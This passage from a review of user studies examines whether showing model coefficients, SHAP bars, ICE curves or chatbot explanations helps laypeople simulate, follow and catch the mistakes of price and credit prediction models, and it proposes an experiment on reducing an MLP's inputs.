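
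Better simulation did not lead people to use the model better. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better on average if they had copied the model's prediction instead of adjusting it. People with the visible two-input model followed it about as closely as people with the hidden eight-input model. The difference was about 0.06 standard deviations in both experiments, well within chance. The first experiment was large enough to make a difference of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation unlikely. In that experiment, people said they were more confident in the visible two-input model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their estimates didn't reflect this. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

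The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. One was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than it would predict for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the model's coefficients corrected this error less. According to the published variance tables, their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the model's inflated prediction in the first experiment (0.19 standard deviations) and about $7,000 closer in the second, where prices were a tenth as high (0.34 standard deviations). For the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's.

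### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload made people who were busy with the coefficients overlook the odd combination of rooms. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who knew the coefficients had guessed a high number for the unusual apartment, which may have raised their final estimate.

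The third experiment changed the order so that its 999 participants first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments, without knowing that a model would help them, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, seeing the model's coefficients did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes. Perhaps they had already noticed the unusual apartments, or their own earlier estimates were a better anchor.

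This experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A weight of advice of 1 means adopting the model's prediction, and 0.5 means moving halfway from one's own estimate to the model's. Again there was no significant difference between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input model. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no difference either. In the analysis tables, visible coefficients appear to have raised the weight of advice by about 0.23 standard deviations, averaged over the two-input and eight-input models. But in the first experiment, visible coefficients had made people follow the model slightly less on ordinary apartments, so they had no consistent effect on how closely people followed the model.

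The fourth experiment tested the overload account directly, with 800 people and only the two-input model. Participants did not guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. Two test apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms; one was 726 square feet and the other only 350. For half the participants, a red message above these apartments pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account.

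The table compares people who could see the model's coefficients with people who could not. It shows how much closer the first group stayed to the model's inflated prediction, again in standard deviations calculated from the test statistics.

| Apartment | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 350 square feet | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The left column shows that visible coefficients caused the problem even without the anchor. The message removed the difference for the larger apartment and roughly halved it for the smaller one, but the halving could be due to chance.

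This fits the overload account but does not prove it. People who noticed the bathrooms but trusted the formula too much would also have corrected more once a message prompted them to. Two coefficients and a constant are also not much information to cause overload. The evidence is stronger for the visible eight-input model. People who saw it were worst at simulating the model, followed it least and made the worst price estimates in the first two experiments, although the researchers looked for that pattern only after seeing the data. Recording where people looked on the screen would help to show whether they overlooked the bathrooms or trusted the formula too much.

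### How far the apartment results apply to MLPs

All the models in these experiments were linear regressions, so two coefficients and a constant fully described the two-input model. People seem to have learned this rule. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who could see the two-input model's coefficients made initial estimates closer to its predictions, before seeing those predictions. An MLP with the same two inputs has no fixed price per bathroom, and showing its weights would hardly help. The nearest equivalent to showing the coefficients would be a plot, which these experiments did not test.

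The experiments also kept all eight facts about each apartment on the screen when the model used only two, so people had information that the model did not use. They may have thought the two-input model too crude, as nobody told them that the other six inputs would barely improve it. In practice, someone who selects inputs may also remove the rest from the display. A person who saw only three bathrooms and 726 square feet would not know that the apartment had a single bedroom, and would have less reason to doubt the price.

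The participants were laypeople working on one familiar task. Doctors or engineers using a model in their own field might notice unusual cases more readily, or be more willing to overrule the model.

### What people read into plots

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) used both strategies on a neural network. They ranked 23 inputs about credit applicants by information gain, kept the top six, and trained a three-layer network to score each applicant's chance of a higher credit limit. Then 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI, studied either ICE curves or SHAP bars for individual applicants.

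Each person answered ten questions about two new applicants. The plot contained the answer to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". One group had only the plot with a short note. A second group had practised with a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the plot, and a third with a chatbot that also supplied a more suitable explanation. Nobody had a chatbot during the test. The table shows how often people recognised that a question was unanswerable.

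| Preparation | SHAP bars (%) | ICE curves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plot and note only | 28.7 | 16.4 |
| Chatbot that explained the plot's limits | 49.7 | 34.3 |
| Chatbot that also gave another explanation | 65.7 | 60.6 |

People did much better on questions that the plot could answer, getting 67.6% right with SHAP bars and no chatbot. They could read the plot but didn't know which questions it couldn't answer.

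In interviews with nine other people, four took a negative SHAP score to mean that the applicant should change that input in a particular direction, the inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable. All nine wrongly assumed that the trends in one applicant's ICE curves would hold for others. In network A, a person who took one ICE curve for x1 as typical would be wrong about half the cases.

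The scoring for ICE curves is probably a little too harsh. Xuan and colleagues counted it as a mistake to use the curves to name the inputs with the "biggest impact", because the curves don't show how much each input contributed to the current output. But a steep curve shows that the output is sensitive to that input, which is one reasonable meaning of "impact".

The chatbots seem to have helped, but how much is uncertain. The groups with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study, and some of their gain may come from the extra practice. The group with the fuller chatbot also improved on the answerable questions, so the gain did not come only from answering "cannot tell" more often. Every participant saw a plot, so the study doesn't show whether plots helped people understand the network.

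Showing several plots together did not reliably correct the mistakes either. When the nine interviewees saw ICE curves, SHAP bars and a third kind of explanation side by side, they often relied on the one they found most intuitive. One had ranked the inputs by their ICE curves, and took the SHAP bars as confirmation that this method was valid.

Technical training may not prevent such errors. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists. All participants in the user study for *FINCH* (2025), a tool for drawing interactions, had a lot of experience with machine learning, but they still found the display of interaction effects the hardest part.

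### Predicting the output from bars

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict which of two labels a model would give to a wine, a patch of forest or a person's income, using five inputs. Each dataset had one model, either an MLP or boosted trees. One group saw only the input values, without explanations. Another also saw bars for the importance of each input, and a third saw attribution bars, which also show which label each input counts towards.

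After ten practice cases, everyone took a test with their bars and a test without them. Results varied between datasets, but in general people with attribution bars in view did significantly better than people who had never seen any bars, and marginally better than people with importance bars in view.

Predicting the model's output accurately is, by itself, weak evidence of understanding. In an earlier interview study with 20 students, everyone who saw attribution bars ended up adding them by eye and choosing the label with the larger total. This method predicts well because the model's output is roughly the sum of the bars, but it requires no knowledge of how the output depends on the inputs.

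The test without bars is more informative. Both groups that had practised with bars still did better than the group that had not, so they had learned something about the model that they could apply to new cases. However, the researchers had excluded 165 people, a third of all participants, who failed questions about the display. The benefit may be smaller for people who don't understand the bars at first.

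The researchers also fitted models of several reasoning strategies to people's answers. When importance bars were shown, a strategy of ignoring the bars and relying on a few favourite inputs best described 22% to 35% of participants, depending on the dataset.

### Feeling that one understands

Some studies ask people whether they understand a plot instead of testing whether they do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people plots from five methods, including SHAP and LIME, with and without a text written by a language model. The text raised self-reported understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The gain was largest for people who had seen the fewest such plots before.

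These ratings may be a poor guide to how well people could use the plots. In the credit experiment, the fuller chatbot raised the share of correct answers by 27 percentage points for SHAP bars and 32 for ICE curves, but people did not rate the plots as significantly easier to understand. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in a model but did not follow it more closely. Higher trust is also useful only if the model is reliable.

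Smaller studies add little to this. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), ten novices and ten experts used partial dependence plots, permutation importance and SHAP, either one after another or all together. The study measured usability and satisfaction with the software, and both groups saw all three methods, so it cannot show what people learned from any of the plots. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people on plots that show an input's effect under different conditions. They answered five warm-up questions with 83.2% accuracy, which suggests that people can learn to read conditional curves, although these curves came from a model designed to be plotted this way.

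Drawings of a network's interior have even less support. In *NeuralVis*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2019) gave ten students a tool for viewing the layers of two image-recognition networks and switching parts of them off. All ten finished the tasks, which included marking the features they thought had decided a prediction. The study had no comparison group, and finishing the tasks does not show that the students marked the right features.

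### Fewer inputs to an MLP

No published experiment seems to have changed the number of inputs to an MLP and measured what people then understood. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage et al., 2019) studied which kinds of complexity in explanations slow people down, but did not vary the inputs to a network. Xuan and colleagues reduced the inputs from 23 to six for every participant, so they had no larger network for comparison.

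The closest result comes from simulated participants. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used their fitted strategies to simulate people predicting an MLP's output from one to nine inputs. On the wine data, accuracy without explanations fell as the number of inputs grew. It fell less with importance bars and rose with attribution bars. The simulated people could only use strategies that real people had used with five inputs, and real people given nine might do something else, such as giving up. The researchers treat these results as hypotheses for studies with real participants.

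A direct test would need two MLPs with nearly the same predictions, one trained on 20 inputs and the other on five of them. Half the people using each network would also get ICE plots. Everyone would predict the output for new cases, say how the output would change if one input changed, and look for planted mistakes. Some of those mistakes should be recognisable only from an input that the smaller network doesn't use, just as the three-bathroom apartment stood out only because it had one bedroom.
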